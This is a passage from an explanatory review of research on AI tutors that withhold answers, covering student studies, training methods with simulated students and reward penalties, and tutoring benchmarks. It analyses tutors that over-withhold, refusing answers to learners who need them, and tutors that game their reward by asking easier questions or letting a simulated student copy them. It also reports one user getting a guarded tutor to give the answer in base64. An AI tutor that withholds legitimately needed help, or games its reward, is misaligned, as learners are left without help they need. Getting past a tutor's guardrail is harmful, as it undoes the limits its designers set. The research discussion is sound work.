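In *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations when using AI Teaching Assistants*, Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues (2025) gave 885 university students an AI tutor with a "See Solution" button. In one week of a beginners' programming course, the students had to write one short function and fix two others. The tutor explained concepts but wouldn't write code. Once students had started a chat, they could press the button to switch off the guardrails and get a full solution, and the instructors had told them they were welcome to.

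Half of the students never pressed it. Another 18% used it on one problem, 18% on two and 14% on all three. On the course's supervised exams, students who never used it averaged 73, those who used it once 72, those who used it twice 73, and those who used it every time 66. Occasional use therefore doesn't look like a warning sign. Use on every problem might be, though weaker students may just have needed more help.

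Deadlines explain only part of students' use of the button. The weakest quarter of the class made 52% of their clicks on the last day, compared with 8% for the strongest quarter, but the weaker students also did most of their work that day. About half of students used the button whichever day they started, except on the first day, when only 35% did.

Students most often said they pressed the button because they were stuck or wanted to check their work. Some said they had run out of time, and a few were curious about other ways to solve the problem. Others admitted to laziness, and one wrote, "don't give us the option to be lazy". Among those who never pressed the button, most wanted to work the problem out themselves. Some had got enough help from the hints, and some felt that looking would be cheating even though the course allowed it.

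The 50% figure gives designers only limited guidance. The exercises were worth 0.1% of the course grade, and the tutor couldn't see the problem unless students described it, which may have irritated some of them into pressing the button. Every student had the button, so the study can't show whether the button helped them learn or kept them from using another chatbot.

### Questions from a tutor that can see the mistake

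A later experiment by some of the same researchers tested whether it matters what the tutor can see. Eastwood, Denny and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails or Roadblocks?*, randomly assigned 132 students in a Python course to one of four tutors for similar exercises. Two only asked questions, and two gave brief explanations. In each pair, one tutor could see the problem and the student's code, and the other could see only the chat. None was supposed to write a complete solution.

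Students then rated how much the tutor had helped them complete the tasks. The question-only tutor that could see their code averaged 3.53 out of 5, while the other three averaged between 4.12 and 4.27. The differences among the four groups were statistically significant (p = .007). Oddly, students rated the question-only tutor that could see their code below the one that couldn't. Perhaps they tolerate questions from a tutor that needs the information but resent them from one that can already see the bug. If so, Ines's tutor should be careful about asking "How did you get from 2 + 3x to 5x?", because she knows it can see her equation.

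The rating measures how helpful the tutor seemed, and 128 of the 132 students solved all three problems anyway. This tutor's other poor results were not statistically significant and could easily be due to chance, with only about thirty students in each group. Seven of its 30 students (23%) also used another chatbot, compared with 9% to 15% in the other groups. Afterwards, 48% of its students could fully explain one of the bugs, compared with 67% of those whose tutor saw their code and gave explanations.

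The number of messages did differ significantly. Students with the question-only tutor that couldn't see their code sent 11.1 messages per problem, while the other groups sent 4 to 5. Those students may just have needed more messages to make progress, so the higher count doesn't necessarily mean that their tutor was the most engaging of the four.

### Pupils who play along and pupils who don't

The same questions can suit one pupil and annoy another. *When AI Only Asks* (Westbye, Eriksen and Blikstad-Balas, 2026) studied 17 lower-secondary pupils in Norway as they prepared to write about their hometown with a chatbot that asked one question at a time and would not write any text for them. Some pupils kept describing the place in detail, and others steered the conversation away from questions they found irrelevant. A third group replied as briefly as they could or repeatedly resisted.

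Pupils often said more when the chatbot asked about memories or about what they could see and hear. Reflective questions worked mainly when they built on such details. The study was small, involved a writing task and had no comparison group, but it gives a designer a reason to start with concrete questions. For example, a tired student may respond more to "What is 3 times 4?" than to "What does the 3 mean here?"

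Human tutors noticed the same impatience in the British trial of Google's LearnLM, where they checked the AI's messages before pupils saw them. One tutor says in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) that pupils quite often got frustrated and lost all interest in the question. The tutor then overrode the AI, which nobody is there to do for Ines at eleven at night.

Some tutors that hold back frustrate people less than the alternative does. In the fence experiment by Asher and colleagues, people found guided correction less frustrating than reading explanations. In a study by Hou and colleagues, people found CoMeT slightly less frustrating than a tutor that only asked questions.

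### Going to another chatbot

Pisan's worry that refusals drive students to an unrestricted chatbot is plausible, but researchers have hardly measured how often that happens.

In the Python experiment, 20 of the 132 students (15%) said they had used another chatbot. Seventeen of them complained of inadequate guidance, and four said the tutor went in circles. The true share may be higher, because some students may not have admitted it and Eastwood and colleagues excluded anyone who hadn't used the assigned tutor, which would include a student who went straight to ChatGPT. But no group had a tutor that gave full solutions, so some students might have used another chatbot whatever the tutor did.

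Some learners stay and try to talk the tutor into giving the answer. If the tutor gives in because they keep asking, they learn to keep asking, but treating every repeated request as a trick would punish students who really are stuck.

A student who leaves the tutor for a chatbot that answers everything may lose more than the practice from one exercise. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports an experiment in which some people had an AI assistant and later worked without it. Performance and persistence declined mainly among people who said they had used it to get solutions, not among those who had asked for hints or clarification. People chose how to use the assistant, so those who took solutions may already have been more likely to give up.

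### When the answer comes first

Evidence from one tool suggests that giving students the answer first may not get them to talk to a tutor. *From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators* describes a 12-day trial of the tool with 12 junior-high pupils in China, who were under pressure from the entrance exam for senior high school. When they photographed a homework problem, the app showed them a worked solution with the final answer readily available. They could then ask about any step that confused them by tapping a suggested question or typing their own.

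Pupils rarely asked follow-up questions or tried extra practice problems. In 140 views of a solution, they opened the follow-up questions 14 times and sent 12. The app also offered similar problems for practice 93 times, and pupils started four. One pupil said there was barely time to finish the homework, let alone do extra problems. The same pupil would rather give up on a problem that was too hard than type out a question.

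But not all of these pupils were copying. One had set up a graph problem correctly but got the wrong result, and seeing the final answer first helped her find her arithmetic error. Others wanted to know whether their own answer was right before deciding if the explanation was worth reading. They used the answer to decide where to spend their time, as did some of the students who pressed "See Solution".

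The numbers come from very few pupils, and only 84 of their 149 attempts to get a solution succeeded, partly because the app broke down for two days. The average wait was 32 seconds. Nobody tested what the pupils had learned. Still, a follow-up rate of 10% makes it harder to blame students' low use of Khanmigo's chat entirely on its refusal to give answers. Typing can't be the whole obstacle either, because both tools offered ready-made prompts that students could use with one click or tap, though they still had to interrupt the exercise to ask.

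Students can like a questioning tutor when the conversation is the assignment. *Structured AI Socratic Homework in Higher Education* (Zabelina, 2026) reports that 52% of students preferred homework done as a Socratic dialogue with an AI, and that they did about as well academically as other students. Ines, by contrast, has a worksheet to finish, and every exchange with the tutor delays that.

### Design choices that might keep learners working

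Small changes to a screen can get some students to try again after a mistake. *Will They Try Again?* (Asher, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 164,532 students in grades 8 to 12 did 17 million practice problems on a South African tutoring platform. After a wrong answer, some students saw a short message encouraging them to try again, some saw the retry button highlighted in orange, and some saw both. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Design Tweaks That Keep Students Learning*, the message led students to try again 2% more often, the highlighted button 9% more often, and the two together 11% more often.

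The orange button had the larger immediate effect, but proportionally more of the message's effect carried over to problems where students saw neither. Both are easy to add, and a trial this large can measure small effects precisely. But the researchers were testing whether students would try again, and didn't vary how much of the answer they got. A student who presses the button may also repeat the same mistake.

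A tutor can start the conversation when a student makes a mistake, so that she doesn't have to ask for help. NUMI's tutor did this, but Oreopoulos and colleagues compared it with having no AI tutor. They didn't compare it with the same tutor waiting for students to ask, so the benefit of starting first is still unknown. More use also doesn't guarantee more learning. Oreopoulos and Low cite a trial in which human tutors got children to use a reading platform more, with no gain in achievement.

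**A visible route to the answer.** Kapoor and colleagues showed that many students will not press a button that reveals the answer, at least when little depends on the exercise. To find out whether the button keeps students from leaving for other chatbots, someone would have to give it to a random half of a class, record the use of other chatbots, and test everyone later without help. None of these studies did that. Until then, the best argument for the button is that students who want to check their work have a good reason to press it.

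None of these studies tested whether students wait more patiently when the tutor explains why it is holding back. The persistence trial came closest, but its message only encouraged students to try again. An explanation takes one sentence, so adding one needs less evidence than a change that takes ten minutes of students' time.

Some indirect evidence supports asking fewer questions in a row. Eastwood and colleagues found that students gave the lowest rating to a tutor that could see their code but only asked questions, and the British tutors cut such questioning short when pupils lost patience. But Eastwood and colleagues compared questions with explanations, not different numbers of questions, and CoMeT changed several things at once. The right number probably depends on the learner, as it did for the Norwegian pupils.

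A tutor could use all four with Ines in one message, as soon as she enters 5x = 20: "The 2 and the 3x don't combine, because the 3 only multiplies the x. Try that line once more, since the next six problems work the same way. If you're still stuck, press 'Show me' and I'll do the step." She would have one thing to try and a way to get help if it failed, though she might still close the tab.

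## Training a model to judge when to answer

A designer can write one good message for Ines by hand, but a tutor needs a suitable reply for every learner and every mistake. Developers have tried to teach models to judge when to answer, using methods that range from a paragraph of instructions to thousands of practice lessons with simulated students. All these methods work against the model's earlier training as a general assistant.

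### Ratings of single replies

Developers usually train an assistant on people's preferences. Raters see two replies to the same message and pick the better one, and the developer fits a scoring model to their choices. In the most common version, the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is

1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose 80% of raters prefer "x = 6" to "How did you get from 2 + 3x to 5x?" The first reply then scores about 1.4 higher, and further training makes the model more likely to write it. The calculation doesn't include whether Ines can solve 7 + 2x = 15 the next day.

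Raters with more expertise would help only a little, because a good teacher may prefer the question but still has to guess how Ines will respond to it. Students' own ratings are probably a worse guide, since Deslauriers and colleagues found that students can learn more from a lesson while feeling that they learned less.

A developer could instead score a lesson by the learner's result on a later test. Each score would then require a learner to complete a lesson and a test, whereas a rater needs only a few seconds. That is why most developers replace the test with an AI judge, or the learner with another language model.

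### A system prompt

The easiest method is a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts in front of every conversation. It needs no training data and can work surprisingly well. In *When Help is Unhelpful*, Zhang, Ross and colleagues stopped transcripts of real mathematics tutoring at moments that experienced teachers had picked out, then had a language model take over as the tutor for three messages. The teachers wanted the tutor to support the student at some of these moments and to push the student at others, for example by asking the student to explain a correct answer.

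The researchers wrote two prompts. One was little more than the instruction "Use everything you know about what makes great tutoring". In the other, they explained when to support a student, when to push, and what too much help looks like.

Macina and colleagues tested several models on 100 of these moments with each prompt. With the short prompt, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 pushed the student without over-helping in 48% of the moments that called for a push, and it avoided over-helping in 67% of all moments. With the longer prompt, these figures rose to 92% and 97%.

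The longer prompt describes what the test rewards, which may explain part of this gain. Three messages are also too few to show how a tutor handles a student who keeps asking. In Pisan's view, a single prompt can't reliably make a tutor warm, questioning, accurate and unwilling to reveal the answer, because these aims interfere with each other when a student applies pressure. In one case logged by Pisan's own system, someone got the model to write out the answer in base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits.

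### Instructions for each turn

A system prompt usually stays the same for a whole conversation. A developer can also send the model a new teaching instruction with each turn, such as "ask for the next step and don't state it", and train the model to follow such instructions closely. Google took this approach with LearnLM. According to Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, LearnLM's training data combined synthetic material with material collected from people. Pisan reports that expert raters preferred LearnLM to strong general models. Google has since built its abilities into the Gemini models.

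This method lets a primary school and a university give the same model different instructions, but someone still has to decide what those instructions should be. In the British classroom trial, the researchers prompted LearnLM to be Socratic. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports that 44.3% of the human tutors' edits to LearnLM's messages adjusted the pace to avoid exasperating pupils. The model was following its instructions, but they evidently didn't specify when it should stop asking questions.

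Under Google's rubric for LearnLM, a tutor should neither give answers away too quickly nor withhold them unproductively. Zhang and colleagues call this underspecified, which is fair, since most people who disagree about tutoring could accept it. A developer can leave the decision to ordinary program code, as Pisan does with a help ceiling, but someone still has to set the rules the code follows.

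### Imitating tutors

A developer can train this judgment into the model by fine-tuning it (continuing its training) on tutoring dialogues. The model reads each dialogue up to the tutor's turn and learns to predict what the tutor wrote, so it learns to imitate the tutors' decisions about when to give the answer, including any poor ones.

Training a model to imitate human tutors can make it give fewer useful hints. In *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on MathDial, a collection of dialogues in which paid crowd workers tutored a simulated student. GPT-4o judged that 64% of the model's replies contained a useful hint before the fine-tuning and 21% did afterwards. Many of the human tutors had written short messages that simply told the student to try again, and the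 model learned to do the same.

Better examples solve part of this problem. When Scarlatos and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on replies by GPT-4o, 91% of the fine-tuned model's replies contained a useful hint. But this method requires a stronger model that already teaches well.

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues fine-tuned a different small model only on simulated dialogues that AI judges had accepted as good teaching. The model gave away the solution in 36% of new dialogues, up from 29% before fine-tuning, and its score on a standard test of school mathematics fell from 86.8% to 79.5%.

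### Choosing between two replies

Preference optimization, unlike imitation, shows the model a worse reply alongside a better one. The developer collects pairs of replies to the same message, and training raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the other. The same kind of data trained assistants to answer readily, so what the model learns depends on who chooses the preferred replies and what criteria they use.

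In *Pedagogical Alignment of Large Language Models*, Sonkar, Chaudhary and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 play both student and tutor in conversations about college biology. Before each reply, the tutor had to label the student's last answer, choose a teaching action from a list, and say which part of the problem they were on. A smaller, fine-tuned model labelled and answered the same messages. Where the two models' labels differed, the researchers marked GPT-4's reply as the preferred one.

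Training on these pairs raised Llama's agreement with GPT-4 on the labels from 64% to 77%. By the eighth exchange of a conversation, the fine-tuned model had fallen from 75% to 60%, while the models trained on pairs stayed at around 75%. This matters for withholding because a tutor usually decides to stop hinting late in a conversation.

The list of actions includes giving the solution after several failed attempts, but Sonkar and colleagues treat a solution as wrong whenever it comes before a hint. So even a learner who has never seen the method would have to get through some hints first. The 77% figure measures agreement with GPT-4, which could be mistaken about when to help.

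Scarlatos and colleagues based their preferences on a prediction about the student. For each turn in a dialogue they collected four candidate replies, one from the human tutor and three from language models, and scored each one:

score = 0.5 × (predicted chance that the student's next answer is correct) + 0.5 × (GPT-4o's rating of the teaching, from 0 to 1)

A model trained on earlier dialogues supplied the prediction. Two replies became a training pair if their scores differed by more than 0.1.

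In one dialogue, a shopkeeper buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 for half a dozen, and the student mixes up the two units. GPT-4o's reply worked out the profit on half a dozen and asked for the total. The newly trained tutor asked only, "how much is $50 divided by 2?" GPT-4o rated the teaching perfect in both replies, but the predicted chance of a correct answer was 0.59 for GPT-4o's reply and 0.84 for the trained tutor's. The formula would score them 0.80 and 0.92, a large enough gap to make the division question the preferred reply.

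Across the test dialogues, the predicted chance of a correct next answer was 0.65 with the trained tutor, compared with 0.49 for GPT-4o and 0.45 for the human tutors. Scarlatos and colleagues found that the trained tutor achieved this mainly by setting smaller, more manageable tasks. That is often good teaching, but a tutor can always raise the chance of a correct answer by asking something easier, and a student who divides 50 by 2 may not understand why half a dozen matters. Two university students also ranked the replies and put the trained tutor's first on average, though their rankings barely agreed (0.06, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

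### A physics tutor that learned when to tell

Earlier research had trained a tutor on how much students learned over whole lessons, rather than looking only one answer ahead. Min Chi, Kurt VanLehn, Diane Litman and Pamela Jordan reported this work in 2011, using Cordillera, a program that taught introductory college physics through typed conversation. At many points, Cordillera could either ask the student for the next step or explain it.

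The researchers first had Cordillera choose at random while real students worked with it. They then applied reinforcement learning, a method that tries actions, scores the outcomes and favours the actions that score well. This identified the choices that went with larger learning gains in each kind of situation. The resulting rules significantly improved students' gains, even though the data came from only a small number of students.

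Nothing in this method favours withholding. If students in some situation learned more after hearing the step, the tutor would tell them. The method worked with so little data because Cordillera chose between a few kinds of move that people had written in advance. A language model can word its reply in endless ways, and trying them all on real students would take far more lessons than a school could provide.

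### Practice with simulated students

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues therefore used a language model as the student. Their tutor, the small model Qwen2.5-7B, practised on 10,000 mathematics problems, with eight complete dialogues for each. After each dialogue, the simulated student tried the problem again several times with the whole conversation available to it. AI judges checked whether the tutor had given away the solution and whether it had been helpful. Training then made the tutor more likely to write the messages from dialogues that scored above the average of the eight on the same problem.

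The reward for a dialogue was

reward = success − penalty × (1 if any judge rejected the dialogue, otherwise 0)

where success is the share of the student's new attempts that were correct.

Suppose a simulated student makes Ines's mistake. As an illustration, say the student gets the equation right 95% of the time if the tutor says "x = 6", and 60% of the time if the tutor helps the student find the mistake. Without a penalty for giving the answer away, the rewards are 0.95 and 0.60, so training favours giving it away. A penalty of 0.20 reduces the reward for giving it away to 0.75, which is still higher than 0.60. At 0.35 the two rewards are equal, and at 0.50 guiding the student earns more, by 0.60 to 0.45.

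The real results follow this pattern. The table gives scores on 500 problems that the tutors hadn't been trained on, with the methods roughly in order of effort.

| Tutor | Rise in the student's success (percentage points) | Dialogues that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B without further training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| GPT-4o with a tutoring prompt | 33.1 | 35.2% |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9% |
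| Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on accepted dialogues | 8.9 | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B trained on pairs of dialogues | 16.4 | 35.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Training that rewarded only the student's success tripled the share of dialogues in which the tutor gave away the solution. Penalties for doing so lowered that share but also somewhat reduced student success. LearnLM produced the second-smallest rise in student success that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues measured, and they suggest it may penalise giving answers away too heavily for students who need direct guidance. They may be right, but LearnLM was also at a disadvantage because the Qwen tutors that got further training had learned from dialogues with the same student model, and LearnLM had not.

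The low figures for giving away solutions also weren't reproduced in a later test. Macina and colleagues tested a tutor from this project in their own simulation, with a different AI judge, and found that it handed over the solution in 83% of dialogues, compared with 93% for the untrained model. Their broader definition of handing over the solution may explain part of the increase from the earlier figures.

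### How a fixed penalty goes wrong

The penalty is the same for every learner, so one that suits Ines can be wrong for another. The three learners below all ask for the answer to 2 + 3x = 20. The numbers for their success on that equation afterwards are again illustrative.

| Learner | Success if told | Success if guided | Guiding earns more when the penalty is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines, who added the 2 and the 3 | 0.95 | 0.60 | above 0.35 |
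| A learner who missed the lesson | 0.95 | 0.15 | above 0.80 |
| A learner who solved it on paper and wants to check | 0.95 | 0.95 | above 0 |

A penalty of 0.50 gives sensible results for Ines and for the learner who missed the lesson. But with any positive penalty, the learner who wants to check her work gets questions instead of a quick confirmation, because she will succeed either way and the reward doesn't count her time.

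A developer who sees a tutor still giving away solutions will naturally raise the penalty. At 1.5, the highest value in the table of results, a dialogue that gives away the solution scores at most −0.5, because success can't exceed 1. A dialogue that the judges accept scores at least 0, even if the student solves nothing. The highest-scoring tutor therefore never gives away the solution, even to a learner who missed the lesson.

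The measure of success is also a problem, because the simulated student can see the tutor's words when it tries again, so the 0.95 mostly reflects its ability to copy. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that measuring real learning would require a delayed test on different problems. The study also included no real students.

### Success on a new problem

Macina and colleagues, some of whom had worked on that project, changed the test for their system Eduardo (October 2026), one of the newest. They built 8,671 pairs of problems with the same structure but different numbers or stories. The tutor helps the simulated student with one problem, and the student then tries the other. During this test, the student can see its own messages from the lesson, but a placeholder hides the tutor's.

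Suppose the lesson is about 2 + 3x = 20 and the test is 5 + 4x = 29. If the tutor says "x = 6" and the student replies "ok thanks", the student has only "ok thanks" to go on during the test. If the student instead wrote "the 3 only multiplies the x, so I take away the 2 first" during the lesson, they can still use that sentence on the test.

The reward depends on how much of the possible improvement the student made:

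gain = (success after − success before) / (1 − success before)

A student whose success rate rises from 0.40 to 0.55 has made a quarter of the possible improvement, so the gain is 0.25. If the success rate falls, the gain is negative, with the size of the drop. The tutor loses part of a positive gain if its messages or hidden reasoning run too long. An AI judge also checks that everything the tutor said was correct and that it did not hand over the solution. If the tutor fails either check, it gets a fixed penalty, however much the student learned.

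The second check is still useful with the new test, even though giving the solution no longer helps the student. A small version trained without the checks handed over the solution in 61% of dialogues, compared with 31% for one trained with them. The student's gain was almost the same, at 0.23 and 0.25 respectively. Handing over the solution brought no benefit but also no penalty, so the tutor kept doing it. This comparison comes from one model size and one training run for each version.

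With the short prompt, Eduardo's largest version (27 billion parameters) supported students in 96% of the moments from Zhang and colleagues that called for support, compared with 83% for Claude Opus 4.8. With the longer prompt, both did so in 98%, but Claude pushed students in 92% of the moments that called for pushing, compared with only 67% for Eduardo. A developer who can afford a frontier model may therefore get more from a careful prompt than from this training. Eduardo's main advantage is that anyone can run it. It also needs much less hidden reasoning before each reply.

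Macina and colleagues also found that requests for the student to justify a step rose from 9.0% to 21.8% of the tutor's moves, though the tutor was not directly rewarded for them. Explaining, which includes showing a worked example, fell from 18.5% to 3.9%. The tutor stopped asking students to work independently altogether, because each practice lesson covered only one problem and letting them work alone brought no benefit before the test.

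The drop in explaining is worrying given the research on worked examples. Under Eduardo's reward, quietly studying a solution earns no credit, because the simulated student remembers only its own messages during the test. The ban on handing over the solution also applies to every learner, so the main flaw of a large fixed penalty remains.

### More varied simulated students

A tutoring model needs to practise on more than one kind of learner to learn to treat learners differently. *PEARL* (2026) describes a simulated student with separate settings for what it knows, how it tends to think and how well it learns, so a developer can produce many kinds of learner. The reward covers the whole dialogue and includes emotional support, which Eduardo's reward leaves out. In blind comparisons, human raters judged that the resulting tutor taught well.

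*StudentSim* (2026) describes a chess tutor trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards from a language model that had been trained to behave like a student. Competitive players rated its advice more accurate, instructive and personal than that of two other tutors, one without reinforcement learning and one whose rewards came from GPT-5.4 playing the student. The researchers present this as a proof of concept.

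Both results are based on people's judgments of the teaching, and neither shows whether anyone learned more. Language models are also unreliable stand-ins for students, no matter how many settings they have. Still, if a simulated student can have missed a lesson, the tutor has a reason to explain something.

### Cases that differ only in the learner

If withholding the answer is correct in every training example, a model can score perfectly without using any information about the learner. It can simply reply with a question whenever a request contains the words "just tell me the answer". A developer can prevent this by including pairs of cases that have the same problem and the same request but call for different replies. In one case, the record shows that Ines completed several lessons on subtracting from both sides correctly and then entered 5x = 20. In the other, the learner was absent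 the week of those lessons and has entered nothing.

A model that always withholds the answer gets half of these cases right. If the developer gives credit only when both replies in a pair are right, that model earns no credit, and nor does one that always answers, so a model has to read the record to score at all.

Zhang and colleagues have the closest existing material. Their 27 teachers marked 1,536 moments in real tutoring sessions. A clear majority chose support for 738 of them and challenge for 260. A tutor that always gave support would be right 74% of the time on those moments, so the researchers use 260 of each kind in their tests. But the support and challenge moments come from different lessons and differ in many ways besides what the learner needs. The teachers were also choosing between support and challenge, which isn't quite the choice between answering and withholding.

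Such cases need labels, and good teachers disagree about them. When more than one teacher commented on a moment, all of them agreed 68% of the time on whether it called for support and 63% of the time on whether it called for a push. Zhang and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to real differences in professional judgment and partly to teachers having looked at slightly different parts of the conversation. They settle each case by majority vote, which treats a 3–1 split like a unanimous decision. A developer could instead keep the split and penalize the model more for mistakes on unanimous cases.

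### A cost for each kind of error

Labels like these would allow a reward with a cost for over-withholding as well as for giving too much away. One simple form, offered here only as a proposal, uses q for the share of teachers who would give the answer:

reward for answering = success on a new problem − 0.4 × (1 − q)

reward for withholding = success on a new problem − 0.4 × q

The next table applies it to the same three learners. The numbers are illustrative. For the learner who missed the lesson, "answering" means giving a worked solution.

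| Learner | q | New-problem success: answering / withholding | Reward: answering / withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 0.25 | 0.50 / 0.60 | 0.20 / **0.50** |
| Missed the lesson | 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.20 | **0.51** / −0.16 |
| Wants to check | 0.95 | 0.90 / 0.90 | **0.88** / 0.52 |

The tutor now gets the highest reward by guiding Ines and answering the other two. When teachers split evenly, both replies lose 0.2, so the reply that leads to more success on the new problem scores higher. The learner who wants to check does equally well on that problem either way, so answering her scores higher only because of the teachers' votes.

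A teacher who reads a transcript is also judging how the moment went rather than what the student learned, which is a reason to keep measured success in the formula. The weight of 0.4 reflects how far the developer trusts teachers when their votes conflict with the test results, and no experiment can fully settle that. The right label can also change within a conversation. A teacher who would withhold the answer from Ines now might well give it to her after two hints have failed, so each case needs labels at several points.

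Developers have tried some parts of this approach, but none of the projects above combined them.

| Part | What researchers have done | What remains a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Same request, different learners | Zhang and colleagues test tutors on equal numbers of moments that call for support and for a push | Training on pairs in which only the learner's state differs |
| Labels from teachers | Zhang and colleagues collected several opinions on most moments and took the majority | Using the split between teachers in the reward |
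| Success on a new problem | Macina and colleagues trained on it with a simulated student | Training a language-model tutor on real students' results days later |
| A cost for over-withholding | Pisan fails any version whose checker sends back more than 5% of replies to honest requests for help | Subtracting that cost from the reward during training |

Pisan's limit comes closest to penalizing over-withholding, but it measures only one form of it, which is how often the checker interferes with a helpful reply, so a tutor that asked ten questions in a row would pass.

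Even the combined reward covers only one problem at a time, and Ines has a whole sheet. A tutor trained on it could guide her well through every equation and never suggest that she do one alone. Fixing this would require practice lessons with several problems, where the reward depends on the last few, which the student does without help. The tutor might then learn to show her the first solution in full, give a hint on the second and let her do the rest alone.

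## Testing whether a tutor judges well

A team that has trained or carefully prompted such a tutor still has to test its judgment. Scoring single replies takes an afternoon and a few dollars, while measuring what learners remember takes hundreds of people and several weeks. It makes sense to score replies first, because a tutor that fails that test shouldn't be used in a classroom.

### Single replies

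Most tutoring benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) stop a conversation partway, have a model write the tutor's next message and score that message. *MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) combines tasks of this kind with others that check whether a model can solve the problem and find the student's mistake. It scores the messages using a small model trained to pick the better of two replies. A tutor's score is the share of its replies that this small model rates above a real teacher's.

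The small model chose an expert teacher's reply over a novice's in 84% of 482 test pairs, so it learned something about teaching. But its training pairs favoured replies with a guiding question and penalised those that gave any part of the solution, so it had little chance to learn that a solution is sometimes the right reply. Macina and colleagues also found that most of the models they tested, which are now old, scored lower in longer conversations, where simple questioning begins to fail.

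*Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation* (2024) introduced MRBench, in which people labelled replies from seven models on eight aspects of teaching. These include whether the tutor reveals the answer and whether the student can tell what to do next. Both need testing, because a vague hint can avoid revealing the answer and still leave Ines stuck. *Knowledge Distillation for Automated AI Tutor Evaluation* (2026) scores Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Flash and ChatGPT 5.5 Instant on four similar measures. According to an automatic judge, all four models recognised the student's mistake in more than 90% of cases, but they made the next step clear in only 46.5% to 63.5%.

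*TutorBench* (2025) scores each reply against criteria written for that particular conversation, and many of its cases include a picture of the student's work. Scale AI kept a conversation only if at least three of five leading models scored below 50% on it. GPT-5 led at launch with 55.65%. By spring 2026, Muse Spark led the Scale Labs leaderboard with 68.55%, ahead of GPT-5.4 Pro, and several stronger models have come out since. Because the cases were chosen to be hard, the scores are weak evidence of how models handle ordinary homework. In the example that accompanies the benchmark, the instructions already tell the model to give a hint, so that case tests how good the hint is but not whether the model can judge when a hint is the right choice.

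*Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026) compares the criteria of four educational benchmarks and finds that several check, in different words, whether the chatbot reveals the answer. *MMTutorBench* (2025) also takes off points for giving a full solution. This is worth measuring, but a tutor can get a perfect score on this criterion without ever helping anyone.

Some newer tests are better balanced. *TACT* (2026) scores English tutors separately on whether they chose a fitting teaching move and whether they gave too much away. Like the test by Zhang and colleagues, Ai2's *TutorMoments* (2026) has a model take over real mathematics sessions. The model can go wrong by helping too much or too little.

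### Two hundred requests for the answer

A team can build a small test of this kind for its own tutor. The test needs 100 cases in which experienced teachers agree that the tutor should give the answer, such as when a learner is checking finished work or has already failed with three hints, and 100 in which they agree that it should hold back. The table shows how four invented tutors might do.

| Tutor | Answers given too soon (of 100) | Answers wrongly withheld (of 100) | Right decisions (of 200) |
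|---|---|---|---|
| Always withholds | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always answers | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Tosses a coin | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Uses the learner's record | 12 | 15 | 173 |

The tutor that always withholds never reveals an answer it should have withheld, but it gets half the cases wrong, which is no better than tossing a coin. A test that counts only wrongly revealed answers would rank it first, above the only tutor in the table that shows any judgment.

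The even split between the two kinds of case prevents a tutor from scoring well by always making the same choice. If 160 of the 200 cases called for withholding, a tutor that always withholds would be right 80% of the time. Real requests won't split evenly, so a team that tests on them should report the two error rates separately instead of one overall score.

Two hundred cases are enough to identify a bad tutor but too few to choose between two good ones. If a tutor makes 15 errors in 100 cases, its true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 23%. The most informative cases are pairs that differ only in the learner's record, like the paired training cases, provided the tutor hasn't trained on the test pairs. The team should also run every case several times, since a language model may give a hint in one run and the answer in another.

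### Whole conversations

A team needs whole conversations to test a tutor's judgment, because a tutor can decide well once and then give in the fourth time a student asks for the answer, or keep asking questions long after they have stopped helping.

*SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models and GPT-5-mini on mathematics, physics and chemistry. A language model turned about 500 problems per subject into 3,135 single requests and 2,820 conversations that tempt a tutor to teach badly. Each conversation has five to eight student messages, which start innocently and build up pressure. In one about the price of socks, the student first asks for an explanation, then says "Just tell me the answer, please" in the fourth message and asks the tutor to do the whole thing in the fifth.

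Three other language models judged each reply or conversation by majority vote. Two doctoral students with teaching experience also labelled a sample. Hazra and colleagues report agreement of 0.76 (1 is perfect), but it isn't clear whether this is between the students and the AI judges or only between the two students.

The best-known result is that the rate of "pedagogical" failures rose from 17.7% for single requests to 77.8% for conversations. This result covers only one of eleven categories, the one about learners trusting the tutor too much, depending on it or becoming attached to it. Across all categories, the average failure rate rose by 6 to 11 percentage points, depending on the subject, though most of the rates were already high.

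Much of the jump could also be simple arithmetic, because a conversation counts as a failure if the problem appears anywhere in it. Suppose a tutor has a 17.7% chance of failing at each message and never gets any worse. The share of conversations with at least one failure would then be

1 − 0.823^5 = 62% for five messages

1 − 0.823^8 = 79% for eight messages

Real failures won't be independent like this, but the calculation shows that 77.8% isn't good evidence that tutors deteriorate as they go. The judges would have to score each message separately to test that. The failure rate in another category, factual and scientific errors, fell from 60.5% to 11.9%. Hazra and colleagues suggest that the extra context helped the models. But the conversations also used different questions and judging instructions, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

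The larger problem for testing judgment is that every case involves a risky request, because the researchers used GPT-5.2 to filter out the others. None of the 48 risks they list is specifically about withholding for too long. Like the test that counts revealed answers, this one would favor a tutor that always withholds. It is still a useful stress test if the team adds an equal number of conversations in which the learner really needs the answer.

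### Pisan's four acceptance criteria

Pisan does test honest requests. A new version of the programming tutor has to meet four criteria before release:

- No full solution reaches a student in a set of attempts to extract one.
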